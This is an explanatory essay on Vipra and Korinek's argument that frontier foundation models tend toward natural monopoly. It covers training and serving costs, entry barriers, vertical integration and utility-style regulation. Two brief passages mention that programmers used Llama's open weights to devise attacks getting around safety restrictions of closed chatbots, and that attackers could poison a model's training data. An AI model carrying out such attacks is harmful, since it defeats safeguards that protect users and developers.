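# Vipra and Korinek on natural monopoly in the market for foundation models

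## The 2023 paper and the idea of natural monopoly

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are large AI models, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to many uses. Training one costs a great deal, but using it to answer one more question costs very little. Water and electricity networks have a similar cost pattern, and they usually have one supplier in any given place. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one producer can supply it at lower total cost than two or more. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek applied this idea to AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a working paper published in September 2023 by the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

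Vipra, a policy researcher, and Korinek, an economist, asked what structure the market for foundation models would take, and what competition authorities and regulators should do about it. They concluded that the market for the most capable models, usually called frontier models, tends toward natural monopoly, and that its leading producers may need to be regulated like public utilities. They expected intense competition among less capable models. They considered the stakes unusually high because a general-purpose model can serve almost any line of work, so its producers may end up competing "for the entire economy".

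Vipra and Korinek's argument rests on the explicit assumption that frontier models already produce economically useful output and will become more useful. In 2023 this still needed some defence, so they cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could raise annual world output by 7%, and the example of Chegg, an education company whose shares fell 48% after it reported that ChatGPT was affecting its business.

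### Authors and funding

Vipra wrote the paper on a fellowship from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Korinek listed affiliations with Brookings, the University of Virginia and GovAI. Brookings disclosed that it receives support from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, and stated that donations had not influenced the findings. Vipra and Korinek declared that they had received no other funding from any interested party and were not officers or directors of one. All four donors had money at stake in the market under study, but Vipra and Korinek still ask regulators to look closely at the ties between large technology companies and AI developers.

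Korinek has since gone to work for the AI developer Anthropic, one of the companies the paper discusses. In June 2025 he joined a ten-member council that advises Anthropic on economic questions, as Hendrick (2025) reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*. In March 2026 the company announced that he was joining its Economic Research team, on leave from Virginia, and Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, describes him as heading its research on transformative AI. These ties came well after the 2023 paper, and also after the rewritten version first appeared in October 2024, so they matter more for reading his later work than for reading this argument. Vipra is pursuing a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell University, according to *Jai Vipra*, a biographical page at the Institute for New Economic Thinking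 (INET). The page lists earlier posts at research and policy organisations and none at an AI company.

### The market in mid-2023

Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the "clear market leader" of mid-2023 because of its GPT-4 model and the commercial success of ChatGPT. They measured concentration by estimated visits to chatbot websites in July 2023 and by the valuations of the leading laboratories. Google DeepMind came second. Its PaLM 2 model was nearly as capable as GPT-4, so OpenAI's lead was partly in the number of customers. Anthropic also competed, with its Claude 2 chatbot, and had substantial funding from Google's parent company, Alphabet.

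Large technology companies backed all of these. Google owned DeepMind, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek treated OpenAI as a company that seeks profit, as monopoly theory assumes companies do. This was reasonable even though OpenAI capped its investors' returns, because the cap on Microsoft's $10 billion investment was reportedly 100 times the amount invested.

There was more competition behind the frontier. In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA 2, a family of models that were free for research and commercial use and had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Falcon and BLOOM were also open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. These models generally lagged behind the best commercial systems.

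People disagreed about whether that lag would last. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that keeps rivals out. The engineer said that outside developers could add features that Google's own teams could not, and that small models could approach large ones by training on their outputs. The memo's example was Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had made by training a small version of Meta's model on answers from ChatGPT. If such copying worked, an entrant could avoid most of the cost of building a frontier model, and the main reason to expect a natural monopoly would no longer hold.

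Vipra and Korinek replied by citing an experiment by Gudibande and colleagues, who found that imitation models do well on general queries but lack the breadth and depth of the models they copy. This answers the claim about Alpaca but provides little evidence on whether a well-funded rival could catch up by other means. Vipra and Korinek also accepted the memo's point that trade secrets may protect a company less than control of the products and developers around its model.

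### What one producer saves

A market is a natural monopoly if one producer could supply it more cheaply than several could. People sometimes also use the term to mean that only one producer will survive, or that the survivor can charge monopoly prices, but these outcomes aren't part of the definition. They depend on how companies compete, and several companies can go on operating in a market that one could supply more cheaply.

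The exact definition compares total costs. Write C(q) for the cost of producing q units. A market with total output Q is a natural monopoly if

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more producers. For a single product, economies of scale are enough to guarantee this. A producer has economies of scale when its average cost falls as its output grows, which happens whenever there is a large fixed cost (paid once, however much the company sells) and a low, steady marginal cost (the cost of serving one more unit).

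An example with invented figures, not taken from either of the authors' papers, shows the saving. Suppose that building a model costs $1 billion and serving each unit of use costs $1. One company that supplies 4 billion units spends $5 billion, or $1.25 a unit. If two companies each build a model and supply 2 billion units, they spend $6 billion in total, or $1.50 a unit. The extra $1 billion goes to building a second model when the market already had one.

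As the market grows, this saving stays the same but is spread over more units. At 40 billion units, the average cost per unit is $1.025 with one company and $1.05 with two. A market with these costs remains a natural monopoly at any size, but at this size a second supplier adds only 2.5 cents per unit.

Economies of scope exist when one company can make a range of products more cheaply than separate companies could. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a language model that plans holiday itineraries and also checks computer code for errors. One company can adapt the same model to both jobs, while two specialist companies would each have to pay for their own.

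Vipra and Korinek make the cost claim most plainly in a footnote, where they write that a single producer would be efficient because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs. They add that such a producer would gain substantial market power. Their efficiency claim treats rival models as interchangeable. If competing laboratories try different methods and learn different things, a second training run does more than duplicate the first, and having one producer saves less than the footnote suggests.

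### How many producers can survive

A company stays in a market if it can cover its costs there, even if the industry's total costs would be lower without it. The number of companies that can cover their costs depends on the size of the market, the fixed cost, and how hard they compete on price.

In a textbook case, again with illustrative numbers, buyers spend a total of S dollars a year on frontier models whatever the price. Each of n identical companies pays F a year to keep a model at the frontier, plus a marginal cost of c per unit. The companies compete on quantity, which economists call Cournot competition. Each decides how much to sell, taking the others' output as given, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total output.

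When total output is Q, the price is S/Q, and a company that sells q units earns a gross profit (profit before the fixed cost F) of qS/Q − cq. If there are two or more companies and each expands until one more unit would add nothing to its gross profit, the price is c × n/(n − 1), where n is the number of companies. The margin over marginal cost is then 1/n of the price, so the industry's gross profit is S/n and each company's share is S/n². A company survives if its share covers F, so the number of survivors is at most √(S/F), rounded down.

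If buyers spend $100 billion a year and each company must spend $4 billion a year to stay at the frontier, five companies can survive, with prices 25% above marginal cost. Together they spend $20 billion a year on fixed costs, while a single producer would spend $4 billion. This market is therefore a natural monopoly by the definition above, even though it has five producers. If the annual fixed cost rises to $25 billion per company, only two can survive, and the price is double the marginal cost.

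If both figures triple, so that buyers spend $300 billion and staying at the frontier costs $12 billion, five companies still survive. Vipra and Korinek remark late in their paper that the large potential market may leave room for more than one producer despite the tendency to natural monopoly. A larger market does leave room for more producers if the cost of staying at the frontier doesn't change, but the number need not rise if developers spend more on each new model as their revenue grows.

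The market supports fewer companies when competition is fiercer. In Bertrand competition, companies set prices instead of quantities. If two companies sell identical products and buyers choose the cheapest, each gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price reaches marginal cost. Gross profit is then zero, so neither company recovers any of its fixed cost F, whether F is $4 billion or $4 million, and the two cannot both survive.

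Real competition falls between these cases. Models differ in what they do well, customers take time to switch, and a company short of computing power cannot serve the whole market even if it is the cheapest. Each of these factors weakens price competition and helps a second or third producer survive. A forecast that only one frontier developer will remain therefore needs evidence about how similar the rival products are, as well as about the cost of training.

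### What a single producer can charge

Even a sole producer may have to keep its prices down if others could easily take its place. William Baumol developed this idea with John Panzar and Robert Willig, and set it out in his presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982). He defined a contestable market as one in which "entry is absolutely free, and exit is absolutely costless".

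Free entry means that a newcomer can match the existing company's production methods and perceived quality, and can judge the profits of entry by the prices that company charges before the newcomer enters. Entry can still cost money. Costless exit means that a company that leaves can recover whatever it spent on entering, apart from ordinary wear and depreciation.

Under these conditions a newcomer can practise what Baumol called hit-and-run entry. In the example with a $1 billion fixed cost, if buyers want 4 billion units and the only producer charges $2, it makes a profit of $3 billion. A newcomer could charge $1.90 and take the customers, then sell its assets and leave once the first company cut its price. The first company can prevent this only by charging $1.25, its average cost. Buyers then get the savings of single-producer supply without paying a monopoly price. Baumol presented the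 perfectly contestable market as a benchmark, and said that real markets rarely if ever meet it.

The condition on exit matters most. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, considered an entrant that must pay a small sunk cost, one it cannot recover on leaving. Suppose the entrant expects Bertrand competition, a price war that pushes prices down to marginal cost. It would then lose the sunk cost, however small, so it stays out. The existing company knows this and charges the full monopoly price.

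Stiglitz's result depends on one company having moved first and on the entrant offering the same product. The calculation would be different for an entrant with a clearly better model. In frontier AI, the leader also has to pay for a new model every generation, which gives rivals repeated chances to release a better one.

Foundation models do, however, fit Stiglitz's description of sunk costs well. He noted that an airline can resell an aircraft but cannot recover what it spent on advertising or on working out its routes. An AI developer can likewise resell or rent out its chips, but it cannot recover the electricity and researchers' time that went into a model nobody wants to buy. Stiglitz argued that research spending is mostly sunk, and that contestability theory is therefore a particularly poor guide to industries where technology changes fast.

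He added that companies may spend so much racing to be first with a new product that they use up most of the gains from winning. Prices can then be well above marginal cost even though no company earns much profit. An AI developer's heavy losses therefore do not prove that its customers pay a competitive price.

Vipra and Korinek use the word "contestable" more loosely than Baumol did, and they cite no work on contestability theory. They want regulators to stop established companies from deterring entrants, for instance through below-cost pricing. None of their proposals would let a company recover what it spent on a failed training run. Even if a regulator removed every artificial barrier to entry, training would still be a sunk cost, so a leading company would still have a chance to charge well above cost.

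## Why the most capable models would have few producers

Vipra and Korinek expected few companies to produce the most capable models, because training is expensive and newcomers struggle to obtain enough chips, data and skilled staff. Tejas Narechania, a law professor, had already made a similar argument about machine learning more broadly in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022). He argued that some applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are high and network effects are strong, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Vipra and Korinek judged network effects to be minor for foundation models, so their argument depends mainly on costs.

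### What it costs to train a model

The fixed cost of a model covers computing power, datasets, staff, energy and other infrastructure. Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and a report that Microsoft spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models. They didn't think such sums would keep rivals out for long, but they expected a serious barrier to come with larger models.

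Training costs have risen steeply since. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that they grow 3.5-fold each year. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys only about 1.5 times as much performance each year, so developers make up the difference with bigger budgets. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) gave a lower estimate of cost growth, 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

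The cost of the most expensive single training run has grown more slowly than Epoch AI's current rate implies. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts data from the same group and finds that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. It about doubled each year, though the underlying estimates are very uncertain. A single run is also only part of the fixed cost. Vipra and Korinek warned that most estimates leave out the trial runs before the final one. That omission is large, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025, several times the cost of any single run in Poleg's chart.

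Vipra and Korinek also repeated a 2022 projection that the compute for one model would cost more than US GDP by 2036 if models kept growing at the same rate. Such projections are a poor guide to future costs. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would multiply any starting cost by about 276,000 in ten years, so growth has to slow well before then.

### What it costs to serve users

Soon after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman put the cost of a conversation at "single-digit cents". Vipra and Korinek accepted that a single answer is cheap, but noted that a business needs to know how many answers it takes to replace a worker and their total cost.

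Spending on running models matters more now. Reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer, and agents use the model at each of a task's many steps, so both need far more compute per task than a short chatbot reply. If this spending grew large enough compared with training, a second producer would add little to the industry's total costs. Epoch AI has compared the two kinds of spending at three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market documents for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The last column of the table divides research compute by revenue.

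| Company and period | Revenue | Research compute | Serving compute | Research compute per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.91 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | $2.68 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | $6.78 |

Anthropic spent 60 cents of every dollar it earned on serving customers, so its marginal cost was higher than the "very low" one Vipra and Korinek had described. But all three companies still spent more on research compute than on serving, and the burden of research compute was greatest for the smallest company. Economies of scale would produce this pattern, although the companies also differ in their prices and in how long they have been selling. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative".

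If two companies had split Anthropic's 2025 customers and each had paid for the full research programme, together they would have spent $10.9 billion on compute instead of $6.8 billion, or 60% more. If use grew tenfold and research costs stayed the same, having a second company would raise total compute spending by only 13%. If research costs also grew tenfold, the increase would again be 60%. Reasoning models and agents therefore weaken the case for natural monopoly only if spending on serving grows faster than spending on research.

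Total spending figures for 2026 don't show which is growing faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Costs per unit of use would help, but Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that the company's stock-market filing doesn't include the cost per token, the small piece of text by which developers measure and bill most use.

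The filing shows that serving costs can behave like fixed costs for a while. Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that must pay for leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. The compute contracts make the business riskier, but they don't make it a natural monopoly, because a company that expects half as many customers can order half as much capacity, though its research programme doesn't shrink in the same way.

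Scarce capacity also makes it harder for one company to serve everyone. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Its average costs can therefore rise when demand exceeds what it planned for, whereas economies of scale would lower them. The shortage may be industry-wide. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an informal estimate that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Efficiency gains relieve some of the pressure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

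### One model for many industries

Vipra and Korinek expected economies of scope to be "very large", though their executive summary is more cautious and mentions only "some".

Vipra and Korinek also described a limit to these economies of scope, which is that adapting a model to specialised work often takes data that only the customer has. A hospital holds the treatment records that would improve a medical version, and a shoe manufacturer holds its own production history. The developer of a general model can sell to both, but it would need similar data to compete with either. Economies of scope therefore favour a few suppliers of models more than they favour those suppliers taking over the industries that use them.

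If a few kinds of work bring in much of the revenue, an entrant may be able to compete by matching the leader only in those. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

### Compute, data and skilled staff

Even a newcomer with enough money may be unable to get the inputs it needs. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek pointed to shortages of cloud servers and to a chip industry with few suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A new developer could in principle rent some of this, but it would need a great deal at once. The largest known AI data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build,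 so an entrant that starts today must guess what a frontier model will require in two years.

In their 2023 paper, Vipra and Korinek relied on a forecast that developers could run out of professionally edited internet text by 2024, and of all internet text by 2040. They concluded that private data would become more valuable, which would benefit large technology companies that hold emails, documents and videos. The first date has passed and progress has not stopped. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. They also anticipated that developers could get around the shortage by generating training data with other models or letting a model practise against itself. Both methods use more compute, so a shortage of text can increase spending on chips.

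Skilled staff were scarce too. Vipra and Korinek reasoned that a newcomer would have to hire people from the leaders and pay them extra to join a company that was behind. Cottier and colleagues found that staff and chips were among the largest costs of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Yet much smaller companies have assembled capable teams. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and later produced GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models for cybersecurity skills, at the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Z.ai's spending may have grown a good deal before it produced GLM-5.3, but a shortage of experts did not keep it out of the market.

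### Whether a lead in data lasts

The main network effect that Vipra and Korinek identified also depends on data. People's conversations with a chatbot can become training material, so a popular model may improve faster and attract still more users. This loop can also help a newcomer. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a summary that the economist Gans had Anthropic's Claude write of his survey paper, describes how a start-up with active users can generate the data it lacks and catch up with a company that began with more. But the start-up first has to reach users, and an established company may have built an inferior model into a product that people already depend on.

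How long a data lead lasts depends on how quickly the returns to data fall. Suppose a model's error rate halves each time its data quadruples. A leader with 100 times as much data as an entrant might have an error rate of 1% and the entrant 10%. If both then quadruple their data, the rates fall to 0.5% and 5%. The leader still has 100 times as much data, but the gap in error rates has shrunk from 9 percentage points to 4.5. Eventually many customers may stop noticing it. If extra data instead gives a model abilities that a smaller dataset cannot, the lead could last.

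Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt identified a different advantage for entrants in *Safety vs. Performance* (2024). In their mathematical model, a well-known company risks damage to its reputation unless its AI meets a demanding safety standard, while a new company faces less scrutiny. The well-known company has to give up some performance for safety, so the new company can match its performance with less data, in some cases much less.

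This advantage depends on the two companies facing different standards, so a law that held both to the same standard would reduce it. Vipra and Korinek also worried that regulation could favour incumbents, because a large company can more easily bear the fixed cost of compliance. Public scrutiny and legal requirements can therefore have opposite effects, even when both are meant to make models safer.

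### Trade secrets and imitation

By 2023 leading developers had stopped publishing much of what they knew. OpenAI withheld the size and design of GPT-4, and Google did the same for PaLM 2. Vipra and Korinek considered this secrecy a growing barrier to entry. Open-weight developers also withhold information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases, and none came with the full recipe for its training data.

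Secrecy has delayed followers by months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared each major open-weight model with the first public closed model to match its score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag could be longer, because closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

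Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, reports a similar lag of about four months. The lag shows little sign of having grown since 2024, although training costs have multiplied, so higher costs have evidently not driven out all the followers. But some of them are large companies, such as Amazon and Meta, that can fund training with revenue from their other businesses.

Part of the catching up may come from distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's outputs. Gudibande and colleagues had found that such imitations fell short, but later results were much stronger. For its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples produced with R1. That model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that learned by trial and error without R1's examples.

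Imitation can therefore transfer real ability, at least in mathematics, where examples are easy to check. DeepSeek, though, was copying its own model and had full access to the written reasoning. A rival that copies a closed model may see only the answers or a summary of the reasoning. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps a follower get close to the frontier much more than it helps anyone move ahead.

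### When a model leads for only a few months

Vipra and Korinek described a market that was growing fast while its technology advanced in occasional jumps. Drawing on research into first-mover advantages, they concluded that an early leader in such a market could stay ahead only by continuing to spend heavily on products, marketing and distribution. If technological change became rapid and sustained, the leader would also have to invest more in research.

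Foundation models are now improving rapidly, which makes it easier for newcomers to enter the market but harder for them to recover their training costs. Newcomers need to match only the current generation of models, so they don't have to repeat the leaders' spending on earlier ones. They can also skip the most expensive part of training by starting from a free open-weight model. But their own models lose value as quickly as the leaders' do. A model that costs $1 billion to train has to earn about $42 million a month above its serving costs to break even if it stays competitive for 24 months, and $250 million a month if it stays competitive for only four. The real difference is smaller because overtaken models keep some customers.

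It has become easier to enter the market than to stay in it. An established developer can fund its next model from customer revenue, while a newcomer needs patient investors or a rich parent company. This supports the 2023 claim about continued heavy spending, but the advantage goes to whichever company can keep spending, which may not be the first to enter.

### A concentrated frontier with competition behind it

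Vipra and Korinek expected stronger competition behind the frontier because developers there can use older chips, smaller models and less specialised staff.

Vipra and Korinek never firmly predicted a single producer, even at the frontier. In the sentence that carries their footnote about duplicated training, they expect "a small number of players". The footnote supports natural monopoly in the strict sense. Their later remark about room for several producers is compatible with it, because that remark concerns how many producers can cover their costs.

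So far, several producers have survived. Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The division between the frontier and the rest also looks much as Vipra and Korinek expected. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open.

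The weaker part of the prediction is that leaders could set prices while everyone else competed for the remaining customers. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. The leader is limited in what it can charge customers who would accept a slightly lower score for that saving, and Cloutier and colleagues describe a growing worry that cheap, capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity. The leaders' pricing power then depends on work for which a model a few months behind isn't good enough.

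## Keeping the market open and regulating the leading companies

Training costs would limit the number of frontier developers even if every company competed fairly. Vipra and Korinek therefore proposed that competition authorities stop the leading companies from adding further barriers, such as exclusive contracts or prices meant to drive out rivals. They also proposed that other regulators set standards for safety, quality and access, because customers with few alternatives cannot enforce them by switching suppliers. These standards were mainly for frontier models, since they expected competition to discipline the producers of weaker ones. They did not want regulators to decide how many developers there should be.

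### Control of computing and products

In vertical integration, one company, or several tied by contract, controls successive stages of production. In AI these stages are chips, cloud computing, models and the products that use them. Vipra and Korinek considered vertical integration a particular threat because one model can be used in products in almost any industry. Integration can also make entry more expensive, since a newcomer may have to invest at several stages to match its rivals' costs.

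In 2023 Google trained its models on chips it had designed, while OpenAI and Anthropic relied on contracts with cloud providers. Through its investment in OpenAI, Microsoft became the exclusive cloud provider for training and serving OpenAI's models. Google was Anthropic's preferred provider. The chip designer Nvidia had tried to make the cloud market more competitive by giving a newcomer, CoreWeave, preferential access to its chips, but Microsoft then signed a deal with CoreWeave for OpenAI's computing needs.

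Microsoft and Google were also adding AI to their office software. Microsoft charged businesses $30 per user per month for it, and Google planned to charge the same, which Vipra and Korinek called "a potential harbinger of an emerging duopoly". OpenAI had given a few companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4 so they could build products before their competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was an early investor in Stripe.

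Vipra and Korinek wanted merger reviews to examine how a deal would affect the cost of inputs and whether it would favour some companies in the markets that use AI. They also wanted authorities to have stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance, because valuable knowledge can change hands before they undo a merger. They thought exclusive contracts and selective early access would need scrutiny even without a merger. As a last resort, governments could break companies up by function, as the United States did with the telephone company AT&T. One version would bar investors in frontier developers from investing in computing or businesses such as search.

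Integration can also benefit customers by removing one of two markups, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence*, the rewritten version of their paper. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers buy 10 − P units at a price of P dollars, and that each unit costs $2 to produce. A single company that owns both the cloud and the model maximises its profit by charging $6 and selling 4 units. A separate cloud monopolist would charge the developer $6 per unit, and the developer would charge customers $8 and sell only 2 units. The integrated company earns $16, while the separate companies together earn $12, so both customers and owners gain from integration. The calculation leaves out rival developers. If the integrated company refuses to sell them computing capacity, customers may lose more from reduced competition than they gain from the lower price.

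### Pricing, agreements and lobbying

Predatory pricing is selling below cost to drive out or deter rivals, with a plan to raise prices later. Vipra and Korinek suspected that companies offered free chatbots to gain market share, and worried that businesses built on cheap access would find it hard to switch if prices rose. They asked authorities to collect cost information from developers regularly, but acknowledged that a predatory strategy is difficult to prove.

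Cost records alone would not show whether a company had set a low price to eliminate a rival. In the earlier example of a $1 billion model, a company that sells 4 billion units has an average cost of $1.25. A price of $1.10 covers the $1 cost of serving each unit but not the full cost of the model. The company might be charging $1.10 to eliminate a rival, or to match a rival that already charges that price. An authority would need evidence that the company expected to recover its losses once the rival had gone.

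Vipra and Korinek knew of no collusion among developers, but thought companies might coordinate prices or release dates, or agree to evaluate one another's models leniently. They wanted to allow agreements that prevent a race to release unsafe models, so they suggested that competition authorities explain which safety agreements are permitted. Companies that made similar agreements to reduce environmental harm had sometimes run into trouble with competition law.

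Lobbying could also protect the leading companies. Google, Microsoft and others had pressed the European Union to place duties on companies that deploy general-purpose models instead of on those that develop them. Google's chief executive had also recommended the EU's data protection law as a template for AI, and some analysts believed this law had helped large technology companies because they could comply more easily. Vipra and Korinek advised regulators to judge such proposals independently, whatever the companies' motives.

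Two further measures concerned the data and staff a newcomer needs. Authorities could require companies to keep certain data in silos, so that a technology group could not use data from one service to train its models. They could also restrict non-compete clauses, which stop employees from joining rivals. None of this would make the market contestable in Baumol's strict sense, and Vipra and Korinek conceded that regulators cannot remove the need for large computing resources.

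### Harms beyond high prices

A monopolist can raise its price by selling less, and has less reason to maintain quality when customers cannot leave. Vipra and Korinek noted that lower output could be desirable if AI caused enough harm to people other than its buyers, for example through bias or unemployment.

Vipra and Korinek were also concerned that much of the economy could come to depend on one model. A bias in the model could pass into every product built on it. If the model predicted demand for consumer goods from gender stereotypes, for instance, many companies could make too much of some goods and too little of others. An attacker could tamper with the training data, or the developer could withdraw access and leave its customers' businesses unviable. Low prices would not remove these risks, and could increase them by encouraging more companies to adopt the same model.

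Concentration could also increase inequality. If one model did nearly all web design, its owner might eventually control most of the knowledge needed for that work. Vipra and Korinek cited falling traffic at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, as an early sign that people were sharing less expertise publicly. Countries without frontier developers could fall behind in production and trade on worse terms.

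As the market grew, developers would have more to gain from influencing the rules. This could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves it instead of the public. Capture would weaken every other measure that Vipra and Korinek proposed.

### Treating developers like utilities

Vipra and Korinek suggested that governments might regulate frontier developers somewhat like electricity companies if their models became important enough to the economy. Regulators could require a licence to operate and make it conditional on safety, prices and service quality. They could audit models, set minimum standards and require companies to report outages. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch developers, just as open banking rules make it easier to switch banks.

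Non-discrimination rules would require developers to offer similar customers similar access and prices. US law already forbids undue preference in the supply of electricity. If a chatbot became a marketplace for other companies' services, these rules would stop its owner from favouring its own.

Vipra and Korinek borrowed another idea from banking, where large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks. Regulators could similarly require frontier developers to spend a proportionate amount on safety research. Vipra and Korinek also asked whether some critical infrastructure should stay off-limits to foundation models.

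Price or revenue caps would be the hardest of these measures to apply. Vipra and Korinek admitted that a regulator may not know a developer's costs or what return it should earn, and that costs change quickly. The company may invest too little or let quality decline if the cap is too low, and may invest too much if the cap guarantees too high a return. In the $1 billion example, a cap of $1.25 covers all costs if the company sells 4 billion units, but if it sells only 2 billion, its average cost is $1.50 and it loses $500 million. The regulator therefore has to forecast demand as well as measure costs. Outsiders still lack basic figures, such as the cost per token that Strauss and O'Reilly complained was missing for Anthropic.

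The fixed cost of compliance, which Vipra and Korinek feared would favour incumbents, could also reduce the number of developers. In the earlier example of quantity competition, five companies could just cover a fixed cost of $4 billion a year each. With any extra fixed cost of up to $2.25 billion a year each, only four could cover their costs, and the price would rise from 25% to 33% above marginal cost. A rule that ties safety spending to a company's size partly avoids this problem, though the amount required of a small developer might not pay for a useful safety programme.

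Vipra and Korinek also wanted sectoral laws to apply equally to AI services and services provided by people. An AI system that screens job applicants should obey the same discrimination law as a human recruiter, and one that gives financial advice should meet similar standards to a human adviser. They described US hospitals where nurses risked punishment if they overrode an algorithm that proved to be right. In one case, an arbitrator held a nurse responsible for a patient's death because she had not overridden the algorithm. Vipra and Korinek argued that liability rules should not push people to defer to AI against their own judgment. They accepted that such requirements could increase concentration, but thought they might also encourage specialised models and so bring in more competitors.

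### Safety and competition

Competition can make AI less safe if developers cut safety research or release models early to get ahead of rivals. Regulators may also find a few developers easier to monitor than many. Vipra and Korinek wrote that one responsible developer would be better than "breakneck competition" if it gave society time to respond. But they doubted that companies' stated commitment to safety would withstand the profit motive.

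Open-weight models add competition near the frontier, but releasing one can also weaken other developers' safeguards. Programmers used the published parameters of Meta's Llama model to devise attacks that got around the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, which are closed models.

Concentration also carries risks, because a developer with monopoly profits can afford more computing power and may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. It can also press suppliers for better terms and use its wealth to weaken regulation. A monopolist has more money for rapid development but less reason to hurry, and Vipra and Korinek did not estimate which effect would be larger. The answer depends partly on whether funding or rivalry mainly drives the pace of development. They recommended keeping the market open while enforcing high safety standards.

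In 2024, Korinek and Vipra gave safety clearer priority. They wrote that the benefits of a competitive market "may have to be sacrificed" if AI comes to pose serious enough risks, and that developers could then no longer release the riskiest models openly. They did not say how dangerous AI would have to become, or who would decide.

Vipra and Korinek's earlier request for guidance on safety agreements has become more pressing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Later that month technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). If rivals agreed to delay new models, they would be restricting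 supply together, as a cartel does, even if their purpose was to protect the public.

### Structural separation and the case for waiting

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) favour earlier and stronger intervention. Both are law professors, and Narechania made the earlier natural monopoly argument about machine learning. They look at the whole supply chain, including the cloud market, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate.

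Vipra and Korinek propose structural separation, which would stop cloud companies from also developing models or applications. The United States applied a similar rule to railways in 1906, barring them from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. A cloud company that sold only computing capacity would have no models of its own to favour. A regulator could also check compliance fairly easily, because it would only need to know which businesses a company was in. To enforce equal treatment within an integrated company, it would have to monitor prices and service for every customer.

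Even a separated cloud company could favour some customers, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add equal-access rules and published prices, and possibly regulated rates. They also suggest publicly provided AI services that would compete with private ones. Vipra and Korinek treated break-ups as a last resort, whereas Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules that prevent harm before it occurs. However, separation could leave fewer developers able to afford frontier training if it forced out Google and Amazon, which fund model development from their other businesses.

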